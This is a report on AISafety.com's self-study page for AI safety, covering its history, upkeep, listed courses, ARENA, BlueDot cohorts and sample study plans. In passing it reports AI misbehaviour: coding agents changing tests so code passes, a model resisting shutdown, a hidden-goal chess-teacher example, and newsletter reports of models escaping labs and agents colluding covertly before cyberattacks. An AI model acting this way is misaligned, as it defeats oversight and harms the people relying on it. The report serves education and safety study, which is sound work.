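# AISafety.com's self-study page and learning AI safety on your own

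## Who makes the self-study page and how it works

AISafety.com's *Self-study* page is a free public list of courses, textbooks and reading lists for people who want to learn about AI safety on their own. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a small nonprofit, maintains it. The copy of 5 May 2026 has 24 entries, ranging from a 75-minute introduction by Google DeepMind to a reading list for a single, very mathematical research programme. The entries usually link to the site of the university, company or nonprofit that made the material.

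AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Governance work concerns the laws, policies and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use AI. Definitions of AI safety differ in how severe the harm must be. The *AI safety* topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use, limits the term to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. AISafety.com has a similar focus. Its homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, describes the site's lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI", so they offer little to someone mainly worried about biased hiring software.

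Many newcomers arrive from unrelated jobs, including members of the site's own team. According to a 25 April 2026 copy of *About us*, project manager Bryce Robertson closed a video agency to work on AI safety after seeing what GPT-4 could do in 2023, and project lead Søren Elverlin was a software developer. People like them may have no degree programme within reach. Some also fail to get a place on a taught course. AISafety.info, a sister site that answers common questions, says in *Browse our introductory content* that the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, a well-known introduction taught in groups, do not accept everyone. It advises unsuccessful applicants to work through the same material alone.

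### From a failed start-up to a list of lists

Elverlin bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017, a year after he founded a Danish AI safety group. In late 2021 he used the name for a company. According to his *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (2023), the company planned to automate office work for businesses with GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, in exchange for data useful for alignment research. He invested about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work to reduce global catastrophic risks, added $50,000. The main customer chose its own in-house version, Microsoft was moving into the same market, and the data looked unpromising. Elverlin stopped in April 2023, after 18 months, and wrote that the organisation would probably pivot to something else.

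It pivoted largely to AED's existing work. AED's volunteers had been building single-purpose sites for some time. *Announcing aisafety.training* introduced one of them, a table and timeline of training programmes with their application deadlines, and mentioned others for local communities and for a map of the field. In early May 2024, Robertson (2024), in *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, announced a merger of two of these sites' newsletters and a combined list on AISafety.com. The whole hub launched two weeks later. Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024), in *AISafety.com*, called it a "list-of-lists" and said they made it because people kept telling them that they could not find the right resources. Most of the lists had predecessors. Elverlin and colleagues credited AED projects for the communities, the map, the events and the funders, and 80,000 Hours, a careers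 organisation, for the jobs. They named no predecessor for the list of courses.

Nonlinear, another nonprofit, had earlier published a spreadsheet of courses and reading lists with *If you want to learn technical AI safety*. The spreadsheet began as an internal document and was about a year old when Nonlinear released it, and one person was trying to keep it current. Nonlinear also told newcomers which curriculum to start with, which the AISafety.com page does not do.

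The hub got a new homepage in November 2025. Robertson wrote in *New homepage for AI safety resources* (2025) that the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The new one was meant to send people to the pages that suited them. The address of the course list also changed, from ending in "courses" in mid-2025 to ending in "self-study" now. The new name is clearer because the site keeps taught programmes on a different page.

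### Staff and money

At launch, the site depended on volunteers and on Elverlin, whom the credits call "project owner and funder". Melissa Samworth designed it, Robertson checked the resources, and a developer known as nemo led the back-end work. Elverlin and colleagues thanked 18 more volunteers by name. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) had funded itself for most of its history. Its 2024 fundraiser, whose stated aim was to let some volunteers go full-time, raised $13,965. A separate AED appeal, *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, shows $0 raised.

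By April 2026 the project had 1.25 salaried employees, according to *About us*, one full-time and one part-time, along with more than 30 volunteers, most of whom come and go by project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides about $100,000 a year, which covers the two salaries and costs such as hosting. The fund uses panels of outside evaluators. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators recommended grants for a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, to make, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Elverlin leads the project and works on the back end, Samworth still does the design, and Robertson describes himself as leading AED as a whole. Once a year the team gathers volunteers for a long weekend of work. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* invited designers, developers and promoters to four days in Blackpool in September, with free accommodation and meals.

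A staff of one and a quarter people is small for a site with eleven resource pages, which limits how thoroughly they can curate the material. They can notice new courses and remove dead links, but they can hardly work through a semester of graduate lectures to judge their quality.

The team says that its two paid members base their decisions only on expected impact. However, two public listings involve the team's own interests. The homepage features the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds the team, as its pick for medium to large projects, and the self-study page includes a course on the theory of agents that AED produced.

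### What an entry contains

Each entry has a title, a description of one or two sentences, the maker's name and one or two of four category labels. Fifteen of the 24 entries have the label "Technical Alignment", seven "Introductory", four "Governance" and two "Strategy"; four entries have two labels. The headings "Category" and "Type" at the bottom of the May copy look like filters, though no entry in that copy shows a type.

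The page gives no order of study and has no standard fields for hours, prerequisites, ratings or tests. Some descriptions include such details. One course is "PhD-level", another has five units, a third is for economists, and a reading challenge lasts 20 days. But this depends on who wrote the description, so a beginner cannot sort the list by difficulty or rule out everything that takes longer than a month.

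Deep Dive, a policy course, is a good case for seeing both how an entry gets onto the page and how much it leaves out. On 17 June 2025 Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025), in *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum. (ENAIS is the European Network for AI Safety.) Nine days later Robertson replied in the comments that he had added it to AISafety.com. The makers had set out the design in some detail:

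- eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading beforehand
- three optional sessions, on law, on the economy and on counterarguments
- a closing project of three weeks or more
- an intended audience of people who have finished an introductory course and do not know where to go next

The entry on the self-study page includes none of this. It calls Deep Dive a "201" course, which readers used to American course numbers will take to mean second-level, and says it helps people get oriented in AI governance. Kambar and colleagues also wrote the course for groups, with each session centred on discussion. Someone working alone gets only the reading list, and would learn this only after clicking through.

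Robertson's forum comments show the same habit elsewhere on the site. Robertson added a new Toronto office to the field map and a Mexican conference to the events list after reading their announcements, and updated an advisory service's entry when it reopened. Readers can also propose additions through a "Suggest listing" button on each listing page, and corrections through a separate button. Neither the self-study page nor *About us* gives a rule for what gets in, so a learner can infer little more from a listing than that somebody on the team thought the material worth including.

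Upkeep was ad hoc until January 2025, when Robertson published a timetable in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* (2025). He described it as a minimum, with the team making other changes as it hears of them. The table compares that timetable with what entries on four of the site's pages show.

| Page | What an entry shows besides name and description | Scheduled checks (January 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
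| Self-study | Category, maker | Full sweep every three months |
| Communities | Platform, level of activity, focus | Full sweep every three months |
| Events and training | Dates, application deadlines; since 2026 also entry bar and cost or stipend | New items twice a week, deadlines every two weeks |
| Funders | Whether applications are open | Status every two weeks, full sweep every three months |

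Three months is a reasonable interval for textbooks and recorded lectures, which change slowly. Whether the team always keeps to the timetable is harder to tell. In the homepage copy of 28 March 2026 the self-study list had last changed two weeks earlier, comfortably on schedule. The donation guide had last changed nine months earlier, although Robertson had promised a full review every six. (A review that found nothing to fix might leave no trace, so this is weak evidence of a lapse.)

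### The page among its neighbours

The self-study list is one of eleven resource pages. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) lists them all and introduces the newest, a toolkit for founders. The others cover communities, events and training, funders, the field map, advisors who offer free calls, media channels, volunteer projects, jobs and donating. Self-taught learners can find general books, podcasts and video channels on the media page, which the team introduced in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, and are more likely to find study partners through the communities page.

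The most important division for a learner is between self-study and training. Anything with an admission process and a start date belongs in the training list. On AISafety.info, *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* likewise directs readers to one AISafety.com list for programmes with application dates and another for "self-led learning". In summer 2026, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues split events and training into two pages and added a standing list of recurring programmes, so that people can plan for rounds that haven't been announced yet (*See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, 2026). They also began to show how hard each programme is to enter and what it costs or pays. The self-study page would benefit from a similar change, showing the hours and prerequisites for each entry.

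Self-study and taught courses are less separate than the layout suggests, because several organisations publish the curriculum of a course they also teach. The homepage's "Learn" section points to the self-study list and, beside it, features a two-track course by BlueDot Impact as the "standard intro course". BlueDot is a nonprofit that runs free online courses in groups. The May list has four BlueDot courses, but none is described that way.

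### What is known about use

Before the redesign, the team asked regular users which parts of the site they knew. Robertson reported that many knew only one or two of the ten pages that existed then, and that they often found the others useful once someone showed them. He did not say how many people the team interviewed, so the finding is better treated as the team's reason for a new menu than as a measure of how common the problem was. Still, it suggests that a fair share of the people who would benefit from the self-study page had been visiting the site without seeing it.

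A member of AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group whose "Navigators" hold guidance calls with newcomers, commented under the redesign post that the Navigators share AISafety.com more than any other resource and could build about a third of their calls around a tour of it. A reader of the 2024 launch post told the team they were not very likely to use the site, since they already knew most of its contents, but were 90% likely to send it to somebody else. *Lots of links*, a long list of AI safety resources, also includes a link to AISafety.com after a series of curricula, for readers who want more. All of these people are friendly to the project, and except for that last link, they are referring to the site as a whole rather than the self-study page. Still, they agree that the site is used largely through referrals from people who already know the field.

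AISafety.com publishes no visitor numbers, so the only traffic figures are outside estimates. Similarweb's *Top 10 safe.ai Competitors* (2026) ranked AISafety.com about 849,000th in the world in January 2026, far behind LessWrong, a forum with a lot of AI safety writing, at about 38,000th. Visitors viewed two pages on average and stayed just under two minutes. Estimates for small sites are rough, and short visits to a directory are hard to interpret, because people may leave quickly after finding a course or after giving up. AISafety.com also publishes no count of how many people open a listed course, finish it or later find work in the field.

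## What the page recommends and how to turn it into a study plan

The list on *Self-study* serves aspiring technical researchers much better than anyone else. Most entries have the technical label. Four have the governance label, and all of those except Deep Dive have the technical label too. The list may once have been slightly more balanced. *Learning Resources*, a page by the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), reproduces part of the list as of 22 October 2025, including a BlueDot entry that had both labels and offered alignment and governance streams. By May 2026 that entry had gone, and none of BlueDot's four current entries has the governance label.

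The site's categories don't help much in deciding what to open first, because "Technical Alignment" covers both a coding course and a bibliography. This report's table instead groups the entries by what a learner would use them for.

| Use | Entries | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First orientation | Google DeepMind's short course, Future of AI, Intro to Transformative AI, Reading What We Can, Existential Risks Introductory Course | 5 |
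| Textbook | AI Safety Atlas; AI Safety, Ethics and Society | 2 |
| University-style lectures | Harvard's CS 2881, Stanford's Introduction to AI Safety, Introduction to ML Safety, Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems | 4 |
| Engineering practice | ARENA, Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering | 2 |
| Theory and concepts | Agent Foundations, Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List, Key Phenomena in AI Risk, Alignment Forum sequences | 4 |
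| Bibliography | Victoria Krakovna's resources, CHAI's bibliography, Arkose's papers | 3 |
| Governance, strategy, economics | Deep Dive, MATS strategy curriculum, AGI Strategy, Economics of Transformative AI | 4 |

### Getting an overview

Someone with a free evening should start with Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, which Vika and Shah (2025) posted on the AI Alignment Forum that February. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) Its recorded talks and exercises cover the alignment problem in about 28 minutes, the company's technical approach in 27 and governance in 18.

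The first part explains why a system with almost any long-term goal might also pursue intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. It also distinguishes two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. In specification gaming, the system satisfies its objective as written, but in a way nobody wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted behaviour in new situations. One exercise asks learners to invent an example of an intermediate goal. A reader of the announcement suggested an AI chess teacher whose hidden goal is to play as many turns as possible. It would confuse the pupil with needlessly complex moves, while allowing just enough progress that the pupil doesn't quit. Anyone who can invent an example like that has understood the first part. The course is one company's account of its own approach and is too short to compare that approach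 with others.

Two of the other introductions are broader. Reading What We Can, by Apart Research, mixes safety basics with machine learning engineering and science fiction. The Existential Risks Introductory Course takes most of its reading from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which AI is one danger among several. Neither is the quickest route for someone who has already decided to focus on AI.

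The two textbooks cover the field at greater length. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) has nine chapters. The first four cover AI capabilities, risks, strategies for reducing those risks, and governance. The other five are technical and cover evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), specification, generalisation, scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge themselves) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), which the Center for AI Safety uses for its own course, draws more on older disciplines. It covers safety engineering, complex systems and rare disasters, then collective action problems, safety standards and international treaties.

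The Atlas team compared the two in their Manifund funding application, *AI Safety Atlas*. They praised Hendrycks's treatment of systems and collective action, but said his book fits evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into a single subsection, while the Atlas gives each a whole chapter. The Atlas actually has no chapter on monitoring, but it covers the other two in much more depth, so it is the better choice for an engineer. Someone from economics or public policy may get more from Hendrycks's book, which is also free to download. Boaz Barak, who teaches the Harvard course on the list, endorses the book at the front of its open-access edition, recommending it even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments.

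The Atlas is also uneven. In the early 2025 application, the team reported that students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7. The team had only one full-time member for more than 600 pages. It also admitted that the generalisation chapter relied mainly on a few papers from DeepMind and MIRI, a research institute. That chapter covers the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and it is worth reading something newer alongside it.

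The lecture courses take more time. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) met on 13 Thursdays between 3 September and 3 December, for two and three-quarter hours each, or almost 36 hours. AISafety.com describes it as a course on technical challenges such as jailbreaks and interpretability, and gives it only the technical label. This understates its relevance to policy readers, because the 2026 schedule also had sessions on AI's economic impact, the regulation of frontier AI, and biosecurity and policy. Enrolled students had to attend in person, and only they can open the course's Canvas and Perusall pages. Outsiders can follow the schedule and the archive of the 2025 course, but cannot join the class discussion.

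Stanford's course is labeled both introductory and technical, and focuses on making AI systems reliable, ethical and aligned. Introduction to ML Safety, also by the Center for AI Safety, is a PhD-level survey of topics such as robustness and monitoring. Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems has 16 lectures on how developers build language model systems. It would suit a programmer who uses these models daily without knowing how they work.

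### Learning to do the technical work

Reading about alignment does not teach anyone to run experiments. Two entries are meant to help with that. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* covers the whole route from beginner to research engineer, with an objective, concrete goals and resources for each level. Its author wrote it partly to plan a career and partly to support students at Stanford AI Alignment, a university group. It assumes the reader is already interested in safety and gives little general advice. It is most useful for finding out which level one has reached.

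ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, has the exercises themselves. It is a London bootcamp of four to five weeks that publishes all its material. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted 33 exercise sets in August 2026, in five chapters:

- Chapter 0, fundamentals (6 sets): PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, then image recognition, optimisation and automatic differentiation
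- Chapter 1, interpretability (12 sets): building a transformer, the design behind current language models, and then taking one apart
- Chapter 2, reinforcement learning (5 sets): from simple game-playing agents to RLHF, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers
- Chapter 3, evaluations (5 sets): designing tests, generating test questions, building agents, and AI control, which limits the damage a misaligned model could do
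- Chapter 4, alignment science (5 sets): replications of recent experiments on models that misbehave

All of chapter 4 dates from early 2026, when ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, announced eight new sets in *New ARENA material*. In one, learners study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In another, they revisit an experiment in which a model resisted being switched off, and test whether it was misaligned or just confused. McDougall also included a failed experiment for learners to diagnose, on the grounds that AI coding agents quickly produce a plausible first version but may later change the tests so that their code passes.

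The new material addresses part of an earlier complaint. Leon Lang, who attended the bootcamp, wrote in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025) that a course with "Alignment" in its name had almost nothing on how to align AI systems. Lang also wanted material on AI control and scalable oversight. Chapter 3 now covers control, but ARENA's call for applicants for autumn 2026 still does not list scalable oversight, so a self-taught engineer should read the Atlas chapter on it.

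Lang reports that ARENA participants spend six to seven hours a day on pair programming, and a commenter on the guide counted 20 days of content (four weeks of five days). That comes to 120 to 140 hours, or 15 to 18 weeks at eight hours a week. This is better treated as a minimum, because the bootcamp leaves out many of the interpretability sets, and all 33 sets at one day each would take about 200 to 230 hours. People also work more slowly alone. On average, participants in ARENA's summer 2026 round guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks without supervision to do what took five in London. The solo learner behind *ARENA learning experience* logged only 42.7 hours on an older version, but skipped a lot.

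Deliberately skipping some material is the right approach. Lang advises people working alone not to do everything. The ray tracing day goes further than later chapters require, and distributed training can also be skipped. Lang recommends doing the day on image recognition networks in full and the transformer day almost in full, since much of what follows depends on them. A learner who gets stuck should look up only the missing piece in the published solution, then close it.

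McDougall used to tell learners not to use coding assistants, but now leans towards letting language models speed up the work and doing only selected exercises by hand. This fits Lang's advice reasonably well. A learner can hand over logging and plotting, but should write the attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) unaided, because the interpretability exercises mostly involve analysing it. Kaieda, who works through the exercises with an AI assistant, mostly got stuck on the shapes of arrays rather than on the mathematics, which is a good reason not to rush the prerequisites. The exercises run in a browser through Google Colab and are free to try, and ARENA has a Slack group for people studying independently.

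Two theory entries make sense only for someone who already finds it plausible that an alignment method which still works for superintelligence will need precise proposals backed by strong theory. AED's own Agent Foundations guide starts from that premise. The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Reading List is narrower and requires serious mathematics. It covers Vanessa Kosoy's programme, which uses the mathematics of learning to analyse what an intelligent agent can know and do. Key Phenomena in AI Risk is an easier way to test one's interest. It covers how risks arise from systems that optimise for the wrong thing, and stays largely neutral about solutions. The Alignment Forum's sequences, by Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and others, present the original arguments at length.

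### Governance and the age of the material

Someone interested in policy has far less to choose from. Deep Dive is the only full governance course. The strategy curriculum from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, is a set of discussion topics on which AI safety research to prioritise. It suits someone choosing what to fund or study better than someone drafting legislation. Arkose's collection adds papers, talks and newsletters on both governance and technical work.

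Both of the main governance entries have also aged. The second version of the MATS curriculum came out on 7 October 2024, according to EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials*, and Deep Dive dates from June 2025. The Center for AI Safety is still active, and its AI Safety Newsletter (2026) gives an idea of how much has happened since. The 2026 headlines include an accord between six AI companies and the White House, the start of a dialogue on AI between the US and China, and the lifting of restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Others report that internal models escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI agents cooperated covertly before cyberattacks. Someone who had read only the two older courses could explain why governments might want to restrict an AI model, but wouldn't know that a government had restricted Fable 5.

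How dated the technical material is depends on the entry. ARENA and the Harvard course are current, and people using older material can use the Harvard schedule as a checklist. It includes sessions on reward hacking (a model earning a high score without doing the task properly), AI systems that improve AI, and the welfare of models. Theory has probably aged least, since most of its arguments don't depend on which models exist. Google DeepMind's short course should still work as an introduction, although its description of the company's approach is nearly two years old.

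The self-study page doesn't give revision dates for individual entries, so a learner can't tell from it whether the resources from Arkose, Apart Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Krakovna are still maintained. A learner can check in a minute by looking for the newest item on each list. A list with nothing from 2026 may still be good for classic papers, but it should not be anyone's main source on how current models behave.

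Two newer syllabuses not in the May copy would help. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from a student group at MIT, covers capability trends, evidence of misalignment and the policy landscape in eight weeks. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* includes recent work on what motivates AI models and how they might take over. The list is easy to plan around because it gives a time for each item, such as 25 minutes for one essay and three hours for the *AI 2027* scenario.

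### Two illustrative plans

The plans below are illustrations, not AISafety.com's advice, and assume eight hours of study a week. Most of the time estimates come from the course makers or from people who took the courses. The main exception is the Atlas, whose nine chapters average about 67 pages. At an assumed 20 pages an hour, a chapter takes a little over three hours and the whole book about 30. CeSIA, the French centre that publishes the Atlas, lists several groups that ran eight-week programmes with it. If they covered the whole book, that pace would mean just under four hours of reading a week, so it seems reasonable.

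The first plan is for a software engineer who knows Python and some linear algebra but has never trained a neural network.

| Stage | Material | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation | Google DeepMind's course; Atlas chapters on risks, strategies and scalable oversight | 11 |
| Trial | ARENA prerequisites (8 hours), then the image recognition and transformer days | 20–22 |
| Selected exercises | 9 to 11 more ARENA days: introduction to interpretability (2), RLHF with background reading (2), evaluations (2), AI control (1), two alignment science sets (2–4) | 54–77 |
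| Project | One experiment, the size of ARENA's one-week final project | 30–35 |
| Total | | 115–145 |

That is 14 to 18 weeks, about as long as all 20 days of ARENA content would take without a project. The project is worth the cuts to the ARENA content. The commenter who counted ARENA's days argued that projects are what lead to further opportunities, and that it is a mistake to put them off for months to finish the exercises. Replicating a published result is a sensible project because you can compare your result with a known answer.

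The trial stage uses Lang's test, which is that someone who can finish the image recognition day can probably manage the course alone. The plan adds the transformer day to make sure. The engineer would know after about four weeks, before committing to the larger part of the plan. If working alone nearly doubles the time for the exercises, as ARENA's summer participants estimated, the plan takes 22 to 29 weeks. An engineer who finds the trial that slow should drop the reinforcement learning days first, unless RLHF is their main interest.

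The second plan is for a policy professional who doesn't code.

| Stage | Material | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation | Google DeepMind's course; the two-hour AI Foundations primer that BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* suggests for beginners | 3 |
| Textbook | First five Atlas chapters, from capabilities to evaluations | 17 |
| Policy reading | Deep Dive's eight main sessions, at 2 to 4 hours each | 16–32 |
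| Catching up | 2026 newsletter issues on laws, company commitments and international talks | 8 |
| Project | A short policy paper, three weeks as in Deep Dive | 24 |
| Total | | 68–84 |

This comes to nine to eleven weeks. The eight hours for catching up are a guess, and someone who already follows AI policy for work could skip most of them. The plan includes the evaluations chapter, its only technical one, because laws and company safety policies increasingly depend on test results, and someone who writes such rules should know what a test can prove. For instance, a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still be able to do it.

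*Featured Projects* has examples you can model your project on. They come from the Center for AI Safety's course, whose participants spend the last four weeks on a project. The best from spring 2025 included Joseph Chiarenzelli's on empowering insiders to make AI safer and Alexander Golubski's on whether China will centralise its computing power. Either topic is narrow enough for one person to research in a few weeks, which makes it a better target than a general paper on how to regulate AI.

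## How BlueDot's courses relate to the page and what a cohort adds

BlueDot Impact publishes the readings and exercises for its courses, so people studying alone can follow the same syllabus as a BlueDot cohort and miss very little of the material. BlueDot selects the participants in each cohort, who meet on a schedule for discussions led by a facilitator who doesn't necessarily lecture. People studying alone miss nearly all of this contact with others.

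### The BlueDot courses on the list

Of the four courses in the May 2026 copy of *Self-study*, BlueDot Impact designed only one for people working alone, *The Future of AI Course*, which takes about two hours. BlueDot says it starts with interactive demos of how current systems work, then covers why very powerful AI could arrive this decade and what it would mean for people's jobs and daily lives.

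The other three are group courses. Intro to Transformative AI covers the technical foundations of AI and some possible futures. It took three hours a day and included expert-led discussions, according to *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*. Economics of Transformative AI was another one-week course. *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* invited economists from academia, government and industry, and required no technical background. AGI Strategy, the broadest of the three, covers how quickly AI might progress, what drives companies and governments to race, what could go wrong and which strategies might help. Most BlueDot participants start there, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*.

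The list no longer matches what BlueDot teaches. A July 2026 summary of courses by BlueDot Impact includes neither the economics course nor Intro to Transformative AI. BlueDot now runs four cohort courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. AGI Strategy is the only one of the four in the May copy, and it is unclear whether AISafety.com has added the technical or governance course since.

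The governance course is the more serious omission, because the page's other governance material is old. BlueDot updated the course's curriculum in September 2026. A local group, AI Safety Montréal, teaches it in its *Frontier AI Governance course*, where the core readings include the 2026 International AI Safety Report, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra and a recent version of Anthropic's safety policy. The course is worth looking up on BlueDot's site for anyone interested in policy.

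### What happens in a cohort

The table gives the current formats from BlueDot Impact's pages for its AGI Strategy, technical, and *Frontier AI Governance* courses. All three are free. Participants do either one unit a day in an intensive week or one unit a week.

| Course | Units | Preparation per unit | Discussion per unit | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Strategy | 5 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 25 hours |
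| Technical AI Safety | 6 | 2–3 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Frontier AI Governance | 6 | 4–5 hours | 2 hours | 40 hours |

BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its older AI Safety Fundamentals courses lasted eight weeks, with 3.5 hours of reading and 1.5 hours of discussion a week, according to *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*. Discussion took up 30% of those 40 hours, compared with 40% of AGI Strategy. A solo learner can finish AGI Strategy's readings and exercises in about 15 hours, but misses a larger share of the course than in the older ones.

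BlueDot Impact doesn't require a particular background, but it does select among applicants. In a post on whether its AGI Strategy course is right for a reader, it asks for people who are already doing something, such as applying for roles, building things or talking to people in the field. It considers "apply for fellowships" too vague a plan. It also uses the application to predict how someone will take part in a discussion of six to eight people. Someone studying alone can start immediately without applying, but misses out on classmates selected for their effort.

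Rejected applicants can easily follow AISafety.info's advice to study the course alone. A free BlueDot account gives access to the full course content, according to AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*. AISafety.info still uses the courses' old names, AI Safety Fundamentals Alignment and Governance, and the closest current equivalents are Technical AI Safety and Frontier AI Governance.

Someone studying alone can also do nearly all of the cohort's preparation. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that even cohort participants marked their own comprehension exercises. It also found that the course often underestimated how long technical readings take. Participants rated the interpretability week's resources highest, but that week also drew the most complaints because several people found the resources very hard. Solo learners should allow extra time for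 that week, since they will have no group to ask.

The two-hour discussion is the main thing a solo learner loses. One facilitator describes how they run it in a guide on BlueDot Impact's blog. Two days before a session, they remind everyone to prepare and ask which part of the exercise each person has picked, so that the group covers several. They write their own answers in advance, which makes it easier to challenge other people's. They ask anyone who arrives unprepared to reschedule. (They used to let such people listen silently, but it was disruptive, and the same people often came unprepared again.)

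BlueDot Impact's public *Template Session Plan* includes activities from the March 2024 alignment course. In a role-play, participants learn that a company will release an extremely capable AI system in 24 hours. They make a plan, then hear that North Korea has stolen the model. In another activity, everyone votes on claims such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", and pairs look for the beliefs behind their different votes. In a third, one person explains a case of misalignment from memory for seven minutes, and the listener then explains it to the group. Someone studying alone can write a plan for the role-play and vote on the claims, but the third activity needs a listener. Explaining the case to a friend would be a close substitute.

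One participant in the 2026 technical course wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the discussions made the material stick in a way that solo reading doesn't, and that the schedule kept them on track through a busy few weeks. This is one satisfied graduate's account, but Jones heard much the same from the 2024 groups.

AGI Strategy ends with a personal action plan, and a solo learner can write one too using BlueDot's template. Graduates of the technical course can apply for BlueDot's separate *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which takes 25 hours and includes weekly one-hour check-ins. A solo learner loses more by missing those check-ins than by missing feedback from other learners. In 2024, when projects were still part of the alignment course, many participants told BlueDot that the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability. Some found the peer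 feedback less helpful because other people were working in different areas.

Participants who complete a course get a digital certificate to share with employers. Solo learners miss this and most of the later support. During the technical course, BlueDot Impact looks for promising participants, introduces them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships, and shares job leads on Slack. Its grants may be easier for solo learners to get, since its November 2026 homepage mentions no requirement to have taken a course. The grants listed there are up to $20,000 for a small project and $20,000 to $200,000 for a career change.

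### Building a group around public material

Learners can also join or start a group that BlueDot Impact doesn't run, because it lets anyone run its courses and adapt the exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking. Organisers must credit BlueDot and make clear that the course is their own. They can issue certificates for their own course based on BlueDot's curriculum, but not for a BlueDot course. BlueDot also publishes its facilitator training and sometimes pays for a venue or snacks. It asks organisers to tell it about outstanding participants, so joining a local group may also give a learner a little of the later support.

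One person can start such a group. Dillan, who has a non-technical background and had applied to AGI Strategy, used the Effective Altruism Forum to advertise a reading group on the course's curriculum.

AI Safety Montréal's autumn 2026 programmes add much more structure. Its version of AGI Strategy meets in person on five Monday evenings, from 23 November to 21 December, with 10 to 12 people and a facilitator. It is free, and the organisers choose applicants who seem likely to prepare, attend every session and use what they learn. Each discussion lasts three hours, compared with two at BlueDot. The organisers still advertise a commitment of about five hours a week, but BlueDot's three hours of preparation plus the three-hour discussion add up to six.

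The group's second programme does the same for ARENA's public exercises in machine learning engineering. According to AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, up to 12 people work from nine to five on 14 Saturdays, from 21 November to 6 March. Applicants share a sample of their code and have an interview. Before the first Saturday, each person spends 30 minutes with the instructor choosing which exercises to do. They can start at any point in the exercises, so on a given Saturday one person may be building a neural network while another is testing a language model. This makes the programme more like a supervised study room than a cohort, which suits exercises that people work through at very different speeds.

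Each participant pays a $300 deposit, which is refunded if they complete the plan and otherwise goes towards running the programme. Anyone for whom the deposit is a barrier can skip it without giving a reason. The 14 Saturdays, excluding an hour for lunch each day, and the recommended three to four hours of weekday study each week add up to about 140 to 155 hours. That is slightly more than the 120 to 140 hours of content in the London bootcamp, and participants can keep a weekday job.

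A solo learner could easily copy parts of this. A friend can hold the $300, and someone more experienced could help decide which exercises to skip in a single call. An instructor who is there when the code breaks is much harder to replace. Both Montréal programmes were still running in early December 2026, so it is too soon to know how many people will finish.

### BlueDot's case for cohorts and its figures

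BlueDot's case for cohorts is about finding talent as well as learning. The 2024 participants said that discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. BlueDot also describes itself as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course". In an older strategy statement, BlueDot Impact starts with finding great people and describes teaching as a way to get them into useful work. On this view, someone who studies alone may understand the whole syllabus perfectly and still be at a disadvantage, because BlueDot cannot introduce a person it has never met to an employer.

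The most detailed career figures come from the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. From the application forms and CVs, it judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. It later looked all of them up online and sent out a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety roughly full-time. (BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.)

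Not all of the rise from 18 to 123 was due to the course. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. They are about 6% of those who received offers. This is a better estimate of what the course changed than 36%, although it depends on BlueDot's own reading of career plans and survey answers.

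BlueDot could have looked up the 108 people it turned down in the same way. They were presumably weaker applicants on average, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but if a quarter of them had also found work in AI safety, the 36% would look much less impressive. BlueDot also didn't know in 2022 who attended or did the readings, so we can't tell from its figures whether people who took part more did better.

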